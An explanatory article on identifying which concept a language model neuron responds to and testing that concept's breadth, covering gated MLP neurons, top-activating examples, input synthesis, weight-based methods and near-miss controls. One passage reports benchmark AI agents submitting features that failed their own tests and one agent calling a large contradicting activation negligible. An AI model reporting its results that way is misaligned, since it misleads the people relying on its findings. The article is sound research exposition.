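# Identifying the concept a language model neuron responds to, and where that concept ends

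## What does it mean for a neuron to respond to a concept?

Large language models are neural networks that predict how a text continues. They contain many small units called neurons, each of which produces one number at every point in the text. For some neurons, that number is large only where the text has a recognisable kind of content, such as the name of a month. Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside neural networks, and some of them study neurons one at a time to find out what each responds to. Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model from Alibaba, has 12,288 neurons in each of its 36 layers, or 442,368 in total, according to the *Neuron Persona Library*, a website where visitors can open any one of them.

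Identifying the concept a neuron responds to usually produces a short phrase such as "month names". Judging whether the phrase is right requires some knowledge of how a neuron works and agreement on what the phrase covers.

### From text to a single number

A language model first splits text into tokens. A common word such as "June" is usually one token, while rarer words break into several. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers, often several thousand long) and updates that vector layer by layer. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines this running state, called the residual stream, as a sum to which each layer adds the outputs of an attention block and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP block processes each token's vector separately.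 After the last layer, the model converts each token's final vector into a score for every possible next token.

A neuron here means a hidden unit of the MLP block. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) examines 12 open models from the Llama, OLMo, Qwen, Mistral, Yi and Gemma families. In all of them, a neuron consists of three fixed vectors: a gate vector g, an input vector u and an output vector w.

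1. It takes x, a rescaled copy of the current state, and computes two dot products, g·x and u·x. A dot product is positive when two vectors point in broadly the same direction, zero when they are at right angles and negative when they point in opposing directions.
2. It passes the first of these through a function called SiLU, or Swish, where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)). Large positive values come through almost unchanged and large negative values come out close to zero. In between, the function dips slightly below zero, to about −0.28 at its lowest.
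3. It multiplies the results to get the neuron's activation, a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x).
4. It adds a × w to the state.

(The Gemma models use a similar function, GELU, instead of SiLU.) The vector w is the same for every text, so context affects only how much of w the neuron adds. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, therefore treat a neuron as a fixed push on the model whose strength depends on the context.

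Older networks often used ReLU, a function that replaces every negative number with zero, and a ReLU neuron's activation is never negative. In the gated design, u·x passes through no such function, so the product can take either sign. Some made-up values show the possibilities:

| g·x | u·x | SiLU(g·x) | Activation a | Effect on the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.86 | 5.7 | adds a lot of w |
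| 3 | −2 | 2.86 | −5.7 | subtracts a lot of w |
| −1 | −2 | −0.27 | 0.54 | adds a little w |
| −1 | 2 | −0.27 | −0.54 | subtracts a little w |
| −6 | 2 | −0.01 | −0.03 | almost none |

A neuron "fires" when its activation is far from its usual level, and it can do so in either direction. The two signs are its poles. They can respond to quite different things, for a reason that a little algebra brings out. When g·x is well above zero, SiLU barely changes it, and the activation is close to

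(g·x)(u·x) = ¼ [((g + u)·x)² − ((g − u)·x)²].

The activation is therefore strongly positive when the state points along g + u, and strongly negative when it points along g − u. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, report that these two directions are roughly at right angles, so a state can point along one and have almost no component along the other. They recommend treating the positive and negative poles as separate units of meaning.

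One neuron in OLMo-7B, an open model, shows this with words about time. Gerstner and Schütze found that its negative pole fires where the state leans towards time-related words but not yet towards "when", and that it then raises the score of "when" as the next token. Where the state leans towards neither, the neuron activates positively and lowers the score of "when" further. They inferred this from the neuron's weights and from example texts. They had picked the neuron because it looked easy to interpret, so it is clearer than a typical case. Which pole counts as positive is an accident of training, because flipping the signs of both u and w leaves the neuron's effect on the model unchanged.

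Even a single pole can be a mixture, since a positive activation can come from two positive factors or two negative ones. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) present a tool that sorts a neuron's example texts by all four sign combinations, and apply it to a last-layer neuron whose output vector points towards "again". When both factors were positive, they saw no pattern in the texts. When both were negative, which happened at about 17% of tokens, the strongest activations came where "again" was a plausible next word, such as just after "once". These activations tend to be small because SiLU never goes far below zero, so a list of the neuron's largest positive activations would have missed them.

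### Concepts as rules

The survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) loosely defines a concept as a group of words that share a linguistic property, such as words ending in "ed" or names of cities. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) need a definition they can test, so in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* they take the meaning of a description to be the set of strings it picks out. Under both definitions, a concept works as a rule that sorts inputs into members and non-members.

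The breadth of that rule is how wide a class of inputs it admits. "Months" is a narrow rule. "Calendar words" is broader, adding weekdays, dates and years, and "time words" is broader still, adding words such as "yesterday", "hour", "soon" and "when". The rule's boundary is the line between the inputs that fire the neuron and the related ones that do not. Knowing the rough breadth still leaves many individual cases open. For example, a neuron for months may or may not fire on "March" used as a verb or "June" used as a person's name. Some cases cannot be decided at the token itself. In "May I come in?", the model processes "May" before "I", so its state at "May" cannot yet settle whether the word is a month or a verb.

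Ordinary English is also vague. For example, Huang and colleagues point out that readers disagree about whether "years between 2000 and 2003" includes 2000 and 2003. They decided that it does. Researchers have to make such decisions before they can begin a test, and the result depends on what they decide.

Suppose now that a researcher runs an invented neuron on 1,000 test tokens: 40 month names, 60 other calendar words, 100 time words of other kinds and 800 unrelated tokens. The neuron fires on 36 of the months, 54 of the other calendar words, 20 of the remaining time words and 10 of the unrelated tokens, 120 in all. For the candidate "calendar words", the results fall into four cells:

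| | Neuron fires | Neuron does not fire |
|---|---|---|
| **Calendar word** | 90 | 10 |
| **Anything else** | 30 | 870 |

Huang and colleagues treat a description as a prediction of when the neuron will fire, and score it in two ways. Precision is the share of the concept's members that do fire the neuron, here 90 out of 100. Recall is the share of the neuron's firings that the concept accounts for, here 90 out of 120. They combine the two in an F1 score, the harmonic mean, which is high only if both are high. (Where researchers use a neuron as a detector for a concept, the names trade places: precision is then the share of firings that fall on members.) The three nested candidates compare as follows:

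| Candidate | Members tested | Members that fire the neuron | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 40 | 36 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Calendar words | 100 | 90 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Time words | 200 | 110 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.69 |

"Months" is too narrow, but only its recall shows this. Its precision is as good as that of "calendar words", so a researcher who tested only month names would see nine in ten of them activate the neuron and might well stop there. "Time words" is too broad. It covers nearly every firing but also includes 90 words that don't activate the neuron.

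These scores depend heavily on the choice of test tokens. If the same test had included only 10 of the wider time words, and the neuron had fired on 2 of them, "time words" would have scored an F1 of 0.87, close to the 0.89 for "calendar words". The scores also depend on the activation threshold for counting a neuron as firing. Huang and colleagues studied an older model without gates and counted any activation above zero. A gated neuron's activation is almost never exactly zero, so a sensible threshold is further from zero. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that neurons in one recent Qwen model have most of their influence on later computation when their activations are in roughly the top or bottom 3% of their range of values.

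### Three claims in one sentence

"This neuron responds to months" can mean that the neuron fires on months, that it fires only on months, or that the model uses it to process months. People easily confuse these claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

Saying that a neuron responds to a concept can mean that it fires on every instance of the concept (recall), that it fires on nothing else (precision), or both. A neuron that fires on every month name and also on every number has full recall for month names but low precision. One that fires only on "December" is precise but misses the other eleven months. Huang and colleagues test precision and recall together, as the claim that a neuron fires on "all and only" the inputs a description picks out. Real neurons can fail this test in ways that seem arbitrary. One neuron in their study, which GPT-4 had described as responding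 to days of the week, fired in a test sentence about Wednesday but did not fire on "Thursday" in another.

Observation alone cannot establish the third claim. A neuron might fire on all months and only on months while later layers get the month from somewhere else. To test whether the model uses the neuron, a researcher has to change the neuron's value. Huang and colleagues propose prompts such as "The year after Y is", where the right answer depends on the concept. The researcher runs the model on one year while setting the neuron to the value it had on another. If the model relies on this neuron for the year, its answer should change to the year after the second one.

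Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, divide causal experiments into those that change the input and measure the neuron's activation, and those that change the activation and measure the output. The first kind, though causal, tests only when the neuron fires. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, also list an intelligible account of when a unit is active and an intelligible account of its later effects as separate requirements for a useful unit of analysis, and ask that the two be consistent.

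The inputs that activate a neuron need not look alike. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that fires both on a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs suggest two unrelated concepts, but in both cases it pushes the model towards the same next token, "John", which an automatically written description of its inputs does not mention. The "when" neuron in OLMo-7B raises a similar difficulty. Many of its strongest negative activations fall on the word "at", in places where "at once" would fit. Someone who looked only at the current token might call it a neuron for "at".

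### When one concept is not enough

A polysemantic neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues found one in a small language model that fired on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers disagree about how common such neurons are, partly because, as Tigges and colleagues note, the label depends on what counts as a single concept. A neuron that fires on months and weekdays responds to two concepts if the candidates are "months" and "weekdays", but only one if "calendar words" is allowed.

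The superposition hypothesis is that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. Each neuron then helps represent many features, which would explain why polysemantic neurons exist. They can also have other causes. Bricken and colleagues describe a toy case with a single neuron and four possible inputs, in which the network predicts better if the neuron fires on two of the inputs than if it fires on one.

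A sparse autoencoder is a network that researchers train to recover such features. It learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a large dictionary of directions, with a penalty that keeps most of the dictionary inactive on any given token. Bricken and colleagues focused on a dictionary of 4,096 features for a layer of 512 neurons. A learned feature needs a description just as a neuron does, and that description can also be too broad or too narrow.

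## How do researchers find a first candidate for the concept?

A researcher usually starts out knowing only the neuron's layer and index. To find a candidate concept, they can look at existing text that strongly activates the neuron, use an algorithm to generate such text, or inspect the neuron's weights.

### Collecting the strongest examples

The most common method is to run a large amount of text through the model, record the neuron's activation at every token, and keep the passages with the highest values. A person or another language model then reads these top-activating examples and proposes what they have in common. Researchers need two such lists for a gated neuron, one for its most positive activations and one for its most negative.

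*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) ran 10,000 prompts and kept the 20 that activated each neuron most. It then cut words from the start of each prompt for as long as the neuron kept at least 80% of its original activation, so the reader doesn't have to guess which part of a long prompt mattered.

*Neuron to Graph* (2023) adds a step that widens the candidate. After trimming a passage, the procedure measures how much each remaining token matters. It uses DistilBERT, a small language model, to suggest replacements for the important tokens, in order to find related passages that also fire the neuron. If every top example contained "June", the replacements might include "July" or "Tuesday". Because the new passages stay close to the originals, this method would miss quite different kinds of text that also fire the neuron.

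### One neuron with three apparent meanings

The best-known warning about top examples is *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021). BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. It places a marker token at the start of every input, and its last layer produces 768 numbers at that token. The researchers took these numbers as a summary of the sentence and treated each one as a neuron, so their neurons are not hidden units of an MLP block.

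They ran 624,712 sentences from four corpora through the model. Neuron 221 seemed easy to interpret until they changed the corpus:

| Corpus | Sentences | What the quoted top sentences for neuron 221 share |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | 164,246 | They ask about the meaning of a song |
| Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset | 58,645 | They open with a date and report a historical event |
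| Novels from the Toronto BookCorpus | 198,085 | A character takes an object out of a briefcase, pocket or coat |

The fourth corpus was a sample of 203,736 items from across Wikipedia. Someone who used only the question-answering passages could easily have reported that the neuron responds to dates.

To see how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues picked neurons at random and collected the top ten sentences for each. They did the same for random directions, each an arbitrary weighted sum of all 768 numbers, and also drew sets of ten sentences at random. Two annotators looked for a pattern in each set. They knew which corpus the sentences came from, but not whether the sentences were top examples or a random draw.

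| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed | Average sentences fitting a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 80% | 8% | 6.8 |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 18% | 6.9 |
| Random draw | 29 | 14% | 38% | 5.1 |

Across the four corpora, a neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

The patterns were mostly real properties of the sentences, since random draws produced far fewer of them. But random directions yielded patterns as readily as neurons did. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a recent review, concludes that in this setting a convincing description cannot distinguish a neuron from a random direction. The review also notes that the original paper gives no confidence intervals. With so few sets, the study could have missed a modest difference between neurons and random directions, but the gap between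 either of them and the random draws is too wide for the small number of sets to cast doubt on it.

This is partly because each corpus covers a narrow slice of English. A linear classifier could identify which corpus a sentence came from with high accuracy, using only the 768 numbers. The top ten sentences from Quora and the top ten from novels therefore came from different regions of the space. Comparing activation strengths often couldn't settle which corpus showed the "real" concept, because the top-ten activation ranges overlapped for 38% of the corpus pairs.

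That explains why different corpora give different patterns, but not why patterns appear at all. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the patterns mainly to BERT placing similar sentences close together. The sentence furthest along any direction tends to have neighbours on the same subject, and those neighbours fill much of the top ten. Consistent with this, the top sentences were more often about as similar to each other as near neighbours are when the set had a pattern than when it didn't. A few unusual sentences also recurred across directions. The 1% of Quora sentences furthest from the rest filled 48% of all top-ten places, although the illusion persisted when the researchers removed them. Annotators also differed in how readily they saw patterns, from 0.56 per direction to 1.6.

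The study did find that some neurons had a consistent relation to particular words, which showed up across the whole range of activations but was hard to see in the ten strongest sentences. The researchers sorted each corpus into five equal bands by activation and counted how often common words appeared in each. Within a single corpus, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the bands for roughly a quarter of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% by chance. 1.9% of pairs did so in all four corpora, where chance alone would produce almost none.

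It is less clear how much of this applies to MLP neurons. The activation function acts on each hidden unit separately, so there is more reason to expect a meaning in a single hidden unit than in a random direction. Nothing comparable singles out one of BERT's 768 output numbers. Dependence on the corpus is a more general problem, however, and *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) recommends choosing the corpus with care or confirming a description on several. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a mildly reassuring result. Many sparse-autoencoder features became less active on a different large corpus, but those that remained active were about as interpretable as before, though this doesn't establish that each feature kept the same interpretation.

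### Why the extreme is a poor sample

A list of top examples shows only the strongest activations, which is a problem even if the corpus is perfectly balanced. Suppose a neuron fires on 3% of the tokens in a corpus of one million, or 30,000 tokens. A list of the top 20 contains only one in 1,500 of these. Suppose also that month names produce activations of about 10, weekdays about 8 and words such as "yesterday" about 5. If the corpus contains at least a few dozen month names, they will fill the list and "months" will be the obvious candidate, even though the neuron also responds strongly to weekdays. In a corpus of novels that rarely name a month, the same neuron could look like a weekday detector.

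*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) measured how much this matters for 150 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It compared descriptions based on top examples with descriptions from its own method, which starts from the weights. A language model judged which of two descriptions better explained why a given passage had activated the neuron. Against the strongest example-based descriptions, the paper's method did best on passages ranked 100th to 500th by activation, where it won 63–69% of comparisons. A simpler method, which combined 20 top passages with word lists from the weights, nearly tied with the paper's method on the 100 strongest passages but fell behind on lower-ranked ones. Ranks 100 to 500 are still very high in a corpus of millions of tokens, so descriptions from top examples start to lose accuracy quite near the top.

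Researchers can reduce the problem by sampling passages at several levels of activation and from several corpora. They still can't find a response to something that none of the corpora contain.

### Writing an input to order

Activation maximisation finds a candidate without searching a corpus. In image models, researchers start from random noise and repeatedly adjust the pixels to raise a neuron's activation, until a pattern such as stripes appears. This is difficult with text because tokens are discrete, and no small adjustment to "June" produces a slightly different word.

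In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) avoided the difficulty by not requiring the input to be a word. They filled one input position with random values and, keeping BERT's weights fixed, adjusted those values over 5,000 steps to raise one neuron's activation. They then looked for the real words closest to the result. They did this for 924 neurons, which were again numbers in the output of BERT's layers, not MLP hidden units.

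The optimised inputs produced an average activation of 42.5, while the best real word for each neuron, found by trying the whole vocabulary, averaged only 1.28. The optimised inputs did not resemble words. Their cosine similarity to the nearest word averaged 0.124. For comparison, "sofa" scores 0.67 with "couch" and 0.15 with "unit". The nearest words to the optimised input for one first-layer neuron were "triple", "slightest" and "serie". For 99.7% of neurons, the word nearest to the optimised input was not the word that activated the neuron most.

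Baeumel and colleagues take this as strong evidence that single neurons in BERT do not encode words. They also mention that the inputs may be adversarial, exploiting quirks of the network in a region that no real text reaches. This second explanation seems at least as plausible. BERT only receives the embeddings of real tokens, so an activation that no token can produce is weak evidence of what the neuron does in practice. The method did work better for groups of neurons. When the researchers chose the 250 neurons that a word activated most relative to each neuron's maximum and optimised a single input for all of them together, the nearest word was the original in 67% of cases.

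Later methods search among real tokens. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, applied one to MLP neurons in Pythia-12B, an open model. For a prompt t, their algorithm tries to maximise

activation(t) − λ × (average surprise of the model at each token of t).

The second term penalises gibberish, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The algorithm keeps eight 12-token prompts, each with its own λ. In each round, it uses gradients to shortlist promising replacements for each token, tries 32 one-token changes to each prompt, and keeps the best prompt for each λ. After 300 rounds, the researcher has prompts ranging from readable ones with moderate activations to strange ones with very high activations.

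A corpus would have revealed that one neuron in layer 10 responded to "for example", "i.e." and "so if". The search also found that it responded to the Spanish "ejemplo" and to misspellings such as "exmaple", and that it fired strongly on odd combinations such as "ie example, if". At a similar level of readability, the synthesised prompts produced activations 1 to 1.5 units higher than the best passages from 500 million tokens of text.

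The same neuron responded mainly to phrases about examples only when its activation was above 5, and many unrelated prompts produced lower values. Across 60 runs from different random starts, each run's highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, so a single run could have ended below 5 and missed the concept. Thompson and colleagues also warn that the prompts with the highest activations may not represent the neuron's ordinary behaviour. Top examples have the same weakness, but it is more severe here because the search can go beyond anything in natural text. For a neuron in layer 3, even the most strongly activating prompts mixed words for components, numbered list items and the word "depending", and no clear candidate emerged.

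Searches have since improved, though much of the work concerns sparse-autoencoder features. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) tested a new algorithm on 486 features of Gemma 2 2B and reached higher activations than a standard gradient-based search for 70% of them. Runs of the standard search from the same starting prompt typically reached activations that differed by about 20% of the maximum corpus activation, showing that the search easily gets stuck. When a prompt from the standard search activated a feature more strongly than the best corpus example did, human raters could usually recognise the concept in it. They did so less reliably with weaker prompts.

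Cardoso and colleagues claim that synthesising inputs helps show how broad a concept is, because a search can separate properties that nearly always occur together in a corpus. Months and years, for example, nearly always occur together in news reports ("June 2019"), so top examples from those reports can't show which of them matters. It is still unclear whether people learn more from synthesised inputs than from natural ones, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites studies that suggest natural examples may be more useful.

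Computing time also limits the method. One pass over a corpus provides examples for every neuron at once, but each synthesis run covers only one. Thompson and colleagues needed about 200 seconds per run on a single graphics processor. At that speed, one run for each of Qwen3-8B's 442,368 neurons would take 2.8 years.

### Reading the weights

A neuron's weights are fixed, so a researcher can inspect them without choosing any text. Researchers usually compare one of the neuron's vectors with the vector the model uses to score each token in its vocabulary, which gives every token a number. If "June", "July" and "August" get the highest numbers, "months" is a natural candidate. Davies (2025), in *Flash Interpretability*, did this for all the input vectors (u) in Llama 3.1 8B in under 10 seconds. Davies found, among others, a "dog" neuron and a "California" neuron, and confirmed such examples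 by setting the neurons' values and observing how the output changed.

Such clear cases may be unusual. Avrahamy and colleagues included a simple baseline that repeatedly took the top tokens from a neuron's scores, and on Gemma-2 it performed no better than chance. They argue that most neurons mix several concepts, which blur together in a single list. Their method, ROTATE, tries to separate them with kurtosis, a measure of how much a set of numbers owes to a few extreme values:

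K = average of ((score − mean) / standard deviation)⁴ − 3.

Bell-shaped scores give a K of about zero. If a dozen tokens stand far above the rest, K is large. Starting from a weight vector r, ROTATE looks for a rotated copy v that minimises

−λ log(1 + K(v)) + 1 − cos(v, r).

The first term rewards a direction in which a few tokens stand out, and the rest keeps v close to the original vector. The algorithm then masks the tokens that stood out and searches again, 50 times in all. The researchers call the resulting directions vocabulary channels. A neuron for time words might have one channel for months and another for weekdays.

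To test the channels, the researchers had a language model describe each one and write 40 passages that matched the description and 40 that did not. A channel passed if the matching passages activated the neuron significantly more than the others. The pass rates were 71% and 58% in the two Llama layers tested and 46% and 47% in two Gemma layers, compared with 17–25% for random channels across both models. These rates are well above chance, but about half of the Gemma channels failed even though the test was fairly lenient. The gains were weaker in early layers, where a neuron's weights line up less well with the vocabulary. Finding a channel requires no text, but the descriptions depended partly on a corpus because the language model that wrote them also received passages that activated the channel.

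Word lists can also miss part of what a neuron does, because the words that activate it can differ from the words it promotes. For example, one neuron in OLMo-7B promotes "when" but often fires on "at".

Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, reads weights in another way, by working out what the attention block passes to a neuron. In the first layer of GPT-2 Small, an old and small model, six of the attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention block) spread their attention over a long stretch of preceding text and depend only weakly on which words it contains. Each head divides its raw attention scores by their total, which stays fairly steady for these six heads, so Gibson measured it once on a single "calibration text" and treated it as a constant. The heads' combined effect on a neuron is then a sum in which every preceding token adds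 or subtracts a set amount, scaled according to its distance. Sorting the vocabulary by that amount shows what kind of preceding text drives the neuron up or down.

For neuron 704, the tokens that raise its activation most include "favour", "centre", "behaviour", "London", "Sydney" and "NHS". Those that lower it most include "favor", "center", "mom" and "Texas". Gibson concluded that the neuron separates Commonwealth from American English. The neuron had not activated on the calibration text, so searching that text for top examples would have missed it. On 1,000 web texts, the simplified sum had a median correlation of 0.95 with the true effect of the six heads across the neurons found this way.

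The approach covers only the influence of surrounding text, and only in the first layer. It does not yet work for models with rotary position embeddings, a way of encoding word order that Pythia and many newer models use. For some neurons, it produces lists of "glitch tokens", odd fragments that suggest no concept.

### A guess of unknown breadth

In Gibson's appendix, a language model, DeepSeek R1, gave the same list of top tokens for neuron 704 a different label, "UK Culture and Governance". Both labels fit many of the tokens, but they would predict different responses to an Australian gardening column, which uses Commonwealth spelling and has nothing to do with British institutions, and to an American newspaper's report on the House of Commons. The list alone isn't enough to choose between the labels, so someone would have to run both kinds of text through the model.

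Top examples also leave open how broad the concept is. If all 20 passages for a neuron contain a month, then "months", "calendar words" and "time words" each fit all 20. Because the neuron fires on every passage in the list, the list gives partial evidence about recall but none about precision, so it can't show that a concept is too broad. If a researcher picks "months" because it is the narrowest phrase that fits, the breadth of the concept depends on the corpus and the decision to stop at 20 passages. At this stage the candidate is a guess about the subject, and researchers have not yet tested how far it extends.

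## How is a candidate such as "time words" tested against broader and narrower ones?

To choose between "months", "calendar words" and "time words", a researcher needs inputs for which the candidates make different predictions. "Tuesday" is one, because only "months" predicts that the neuron won't fire. "Later" is another, because only "time words" predicts that it will. Another sentence about June won't help, since all three candidates predict that the neuron will fire.

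Researchers test the candidates with a controlled experiment. They list the rival candidates, build groups of inputs that some candidates cover and others don't, and decide which results would count against which candidate. Only then do they run the model.

### Choosing near misses in advance

*Failing to Falsify* (2026) studies language models' tendency to test a hypothesis only on cases that should confirm it, using a game in which a hidden rule determines which objects switch on a device. One of its prompts instructs the player to state a hypothesis, pick out one feature of it and test the opposite. If the hypothesis still holds, that feature is probably irrelevant. For a neuron that appears to respond to capitalised English month names, the tests would be a month in lower case, a month in French and a capitalised word that isn't a month.

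Near misses like these can rule out a candidate that seems right. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026), AI agents searched Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT for the sparse-autoencoder feature that best matched a given concept. For the concept "cat", Claude Opus 5 found a feature whose activation reached 32.92 on sentences about cats. The agent then tested the feature on "Copycat killer" (44.00) and "Catalytic converter" (24.54), concluded that it detected the letters "cat", and rejected it.

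Random text would probably not have exposed the mistake, because few random passages contain those letters in another word. The same caution applies to a result from Tigges and colleagues, in which a judge model used their descriptions to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage. The comparison passages were random text. If a neuron fires on calendar words, the description "months" might do nearly as well as "calendar words" in such a test, because many random passages contain no calendar words.

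Researchers should also fix the groups before they see any activations. Otherwise, they could easily put "Ramadan" with religious words because the neuron fired weakly on it, and "Easter" with the calendar because the neuron fired strongly on it. Tan and colleagues scored the agents on texts the agents had never seen, some of which expressed the concept, some of which were easy to confuse with it and some of which were unrelated. The test for Portuguese used eight Portuguese sentences and twelve controls. Three agents had chosen features that did not fire on an ordinary Portuguese passage about rain but fired on English text such as a warranty statement.

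Good controls don't help if the researcher misreads them. In the Portuguese task, Claude Opus 5 wrote the same sentence in Portuguese, Spanish and English. The feature it chose activated more strongly on the English (4.50) than on the Portuguese (3.81), but it submitted the feature anyway. Another agent, GLM-5.2, was looking for a feature for clinical symptoms. The feature it chose reached 70.25 on a medical history that mentioned no symptoms, and the agent's report dismissed that activation as negligible.

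One remedy is to set a pass mark beforehand. In the workflow of *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), an agent writes 24 test inputs by default, a mixture of positive, negative, edge and adversarial cases, and aims for 80% accuracy. A single overall mark is a weak test of breadth, though. Twenty correct answers are enough to pass, so if there are six cases of each kind, a description that is too broad could get four of the six adversarial cases wrong and still succeed. Separate results for each group would expose the problem. (Scoring formulas can have a similar weakness, which *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* checks for by randomly shrinking or enlarging a correct concept and seeing whether the score falls.)

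### An invented calendar neuron

Suppose all the top examples for a neuron contain English month names. A researcher lists six candidates: English months, months in any language, named parts of the calendar, all time words, words spelled like a month, and capitalised names. They write 50 sentences for each of eleven groups and record the neuron's activation at one word in each sentence. The neuron and all the numbers below are invented.

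| Group | Example (measured word in italics) | Mean activation | Candidate that the result counts against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | We met in *June* | 4.0 | None of the six |
| French months | Nous partons en *juin* | 3.5 | English months |
| Weekdays | They arrive on *Tuesday* | 3.1 | Months in any language |
| Seasons | It snowed last *winter* | 2.6 | Capitalised names |
| Holidays | We visited at *Easter* | 2.2 | Months in any language |
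| Durations | It took three *weeks* | 0.4 | All time words |
| Clock times | Dinner is at *six* | 0.3 | All time words |
| "Later" | I'll explain *later* | 0.1 | All time words |
| "May" as a verb | She *may* disagree | 0.2 | Words with the spelling of a month |
| "March" as a walk | After a long *march* | 0.4 | Words with the spelling of a month |
| Other capitalised names | We met in *Paris* | 0.1 | Capitalised names |

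The tests rule out every candidate except "named parts of the calendar". The French months are especially useful because French doesn't capitalise month names and several of them look little like the English ones. "Juin" and "août" are better choices than "septembre", which shares most of its letters with "September". If the neuron's activation had stayed near zero on the French months, though, the researcher would have needed further tests to find out whether the language, the spelling or the missing capital was responsible.

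The holidays also rule out "periods that divide up the week or the year", a candidate the researcher might not have listed. Weekdays, months and seasons fit that description, but Easter doesn't. Without the holiday group, the two labels would have fit the results equally well.

A neuron this broad is plausible. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) trained an autoencoder on GPT-2 Small whose units each consist of six numbers, and found one unit that responded to days, months, years and seasons. The different kinds of word occupied distinct regions within the unit. A neuron has only one number at each token, so it can distinguish months from seasons only by how strongly it fires. The invented neuron's activations fall from 4.0 for months to 2.2 for holidays, and choosing a cutoff along such a decline is a separate decision.

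A group's mean can hide differences between its words, so the researcher should also look at the mean for each word. The months' mean of 4.0 could come from eleven months that average 4.36 and one that averages zero. The holidays' mean of 2.2 might come from half the holidays averaging 4.2 and the other half 0.2, in which case the concept's real boundary divides the holidays.

The surviving label also covers more than the experiment tested. Years, decades, dates such as "the 14th" and business terms such as "the third quarter" all arguably name parts of the calendar, but none of the groups contained them. The researcher would need to test each kind of term in its own group to say whether it falls inside the concept.

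### Other explanations for the same activations

In the table, most of the months follow "in" and the weekdays follow "on". A neuron that responded to those prepositions, or to the phrases they start, might produce some of the same numbers. "We met in Paris" is included partly to check this, because it differs from "We met in June" only in the last word. The weekdays need a similar comparison sentence, such as "They arrive on foot".

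A neighbouring word can also make a description of a date feature inaccurate. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) uses an automatically written description of a "date expressions" feature as firing on the number of the day. But in the dates quoted as support, such as "January 1", "March 19" and "1 January", the number always stands beside a month. Word order could help separate the effect of the number from that of the month, because the model has already processed the month when it reaches the "1" in "January 1", but not when it reaches the "1" in "1 January". A researcher could compare the feature's response to these dates with its response to "page 1" and to "January" on its own.

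A word's position in its sentence is another possible confound. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018) looked for neurons that track this position. The top neuron's activations were strongly negative at the beginning of a sentence, near zero in the middle and strongly positive at the end. If a researcher put every month at the end of a sentence and every control word at the beginning, this neuron would look like a month detector. The months and the control words should therefore appear in the same range of positions.

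The same study found a neuron whose ten strongest words were nine months and "presidential", with March, June and November missing. "Presidential" might be a second concept, or the neuron might have been responding to dates near the word in the study's text. Testing the neuron on sentences that contain "presidential" but no date would help decide which.

Capital letters complicate the "may" group. "May" and "may" are different tokens, so a low activation on the verb could just mean that the neuron never responds to the lower-case token. A fairer near miss has the capital but a different meaning, as in the headline "Interest Rates May Rise" or the name "Theresa May". In both, the earlier words already show that "May" is not the month. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tells the model that writes its descriptions to consider capitals and punctuation where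 they seem relevant, and that a neuron may fire on only a piece of a word. French months often split into pieces, so the researcher has to choose which piece to measure the activation on. The last is usually the sensible choice, since the language model has processed the whole word by then.

For concepts that spread over a whole sentence, Tan and colleagues averaged the three highest token activations in each text, because a single borrowed Portuguese word in a vocabulary list had produced an activation of 5.56, higher than the 2.96 per token of a full Portuguese sentence. The same average would suit the calendar neuron badly, because a sentence with activations of 4.0 at "June" and 0.1 at each of its next two highest tokens would score only 1.4.

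A neuron can also respond to both spelling and meaning. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, describes a neuron that detected "iy", grew during training to detect "diy", and then came to detect "do it yourself", which does not contain the sequence "iy". A test designed to choose between spelling and meaning would give a confusing result for a neuron like this.

Finally, a text can convey a time of year without any time word. "The leaves were turning, and the shops had pumpkins in their windows" points to autumn. If the calendar neuron fires on this sentence, the word "named" makes the description "named parts of the calendar" too narrow. The researcher should check the whole sentence, since the neuron could respond at any word.

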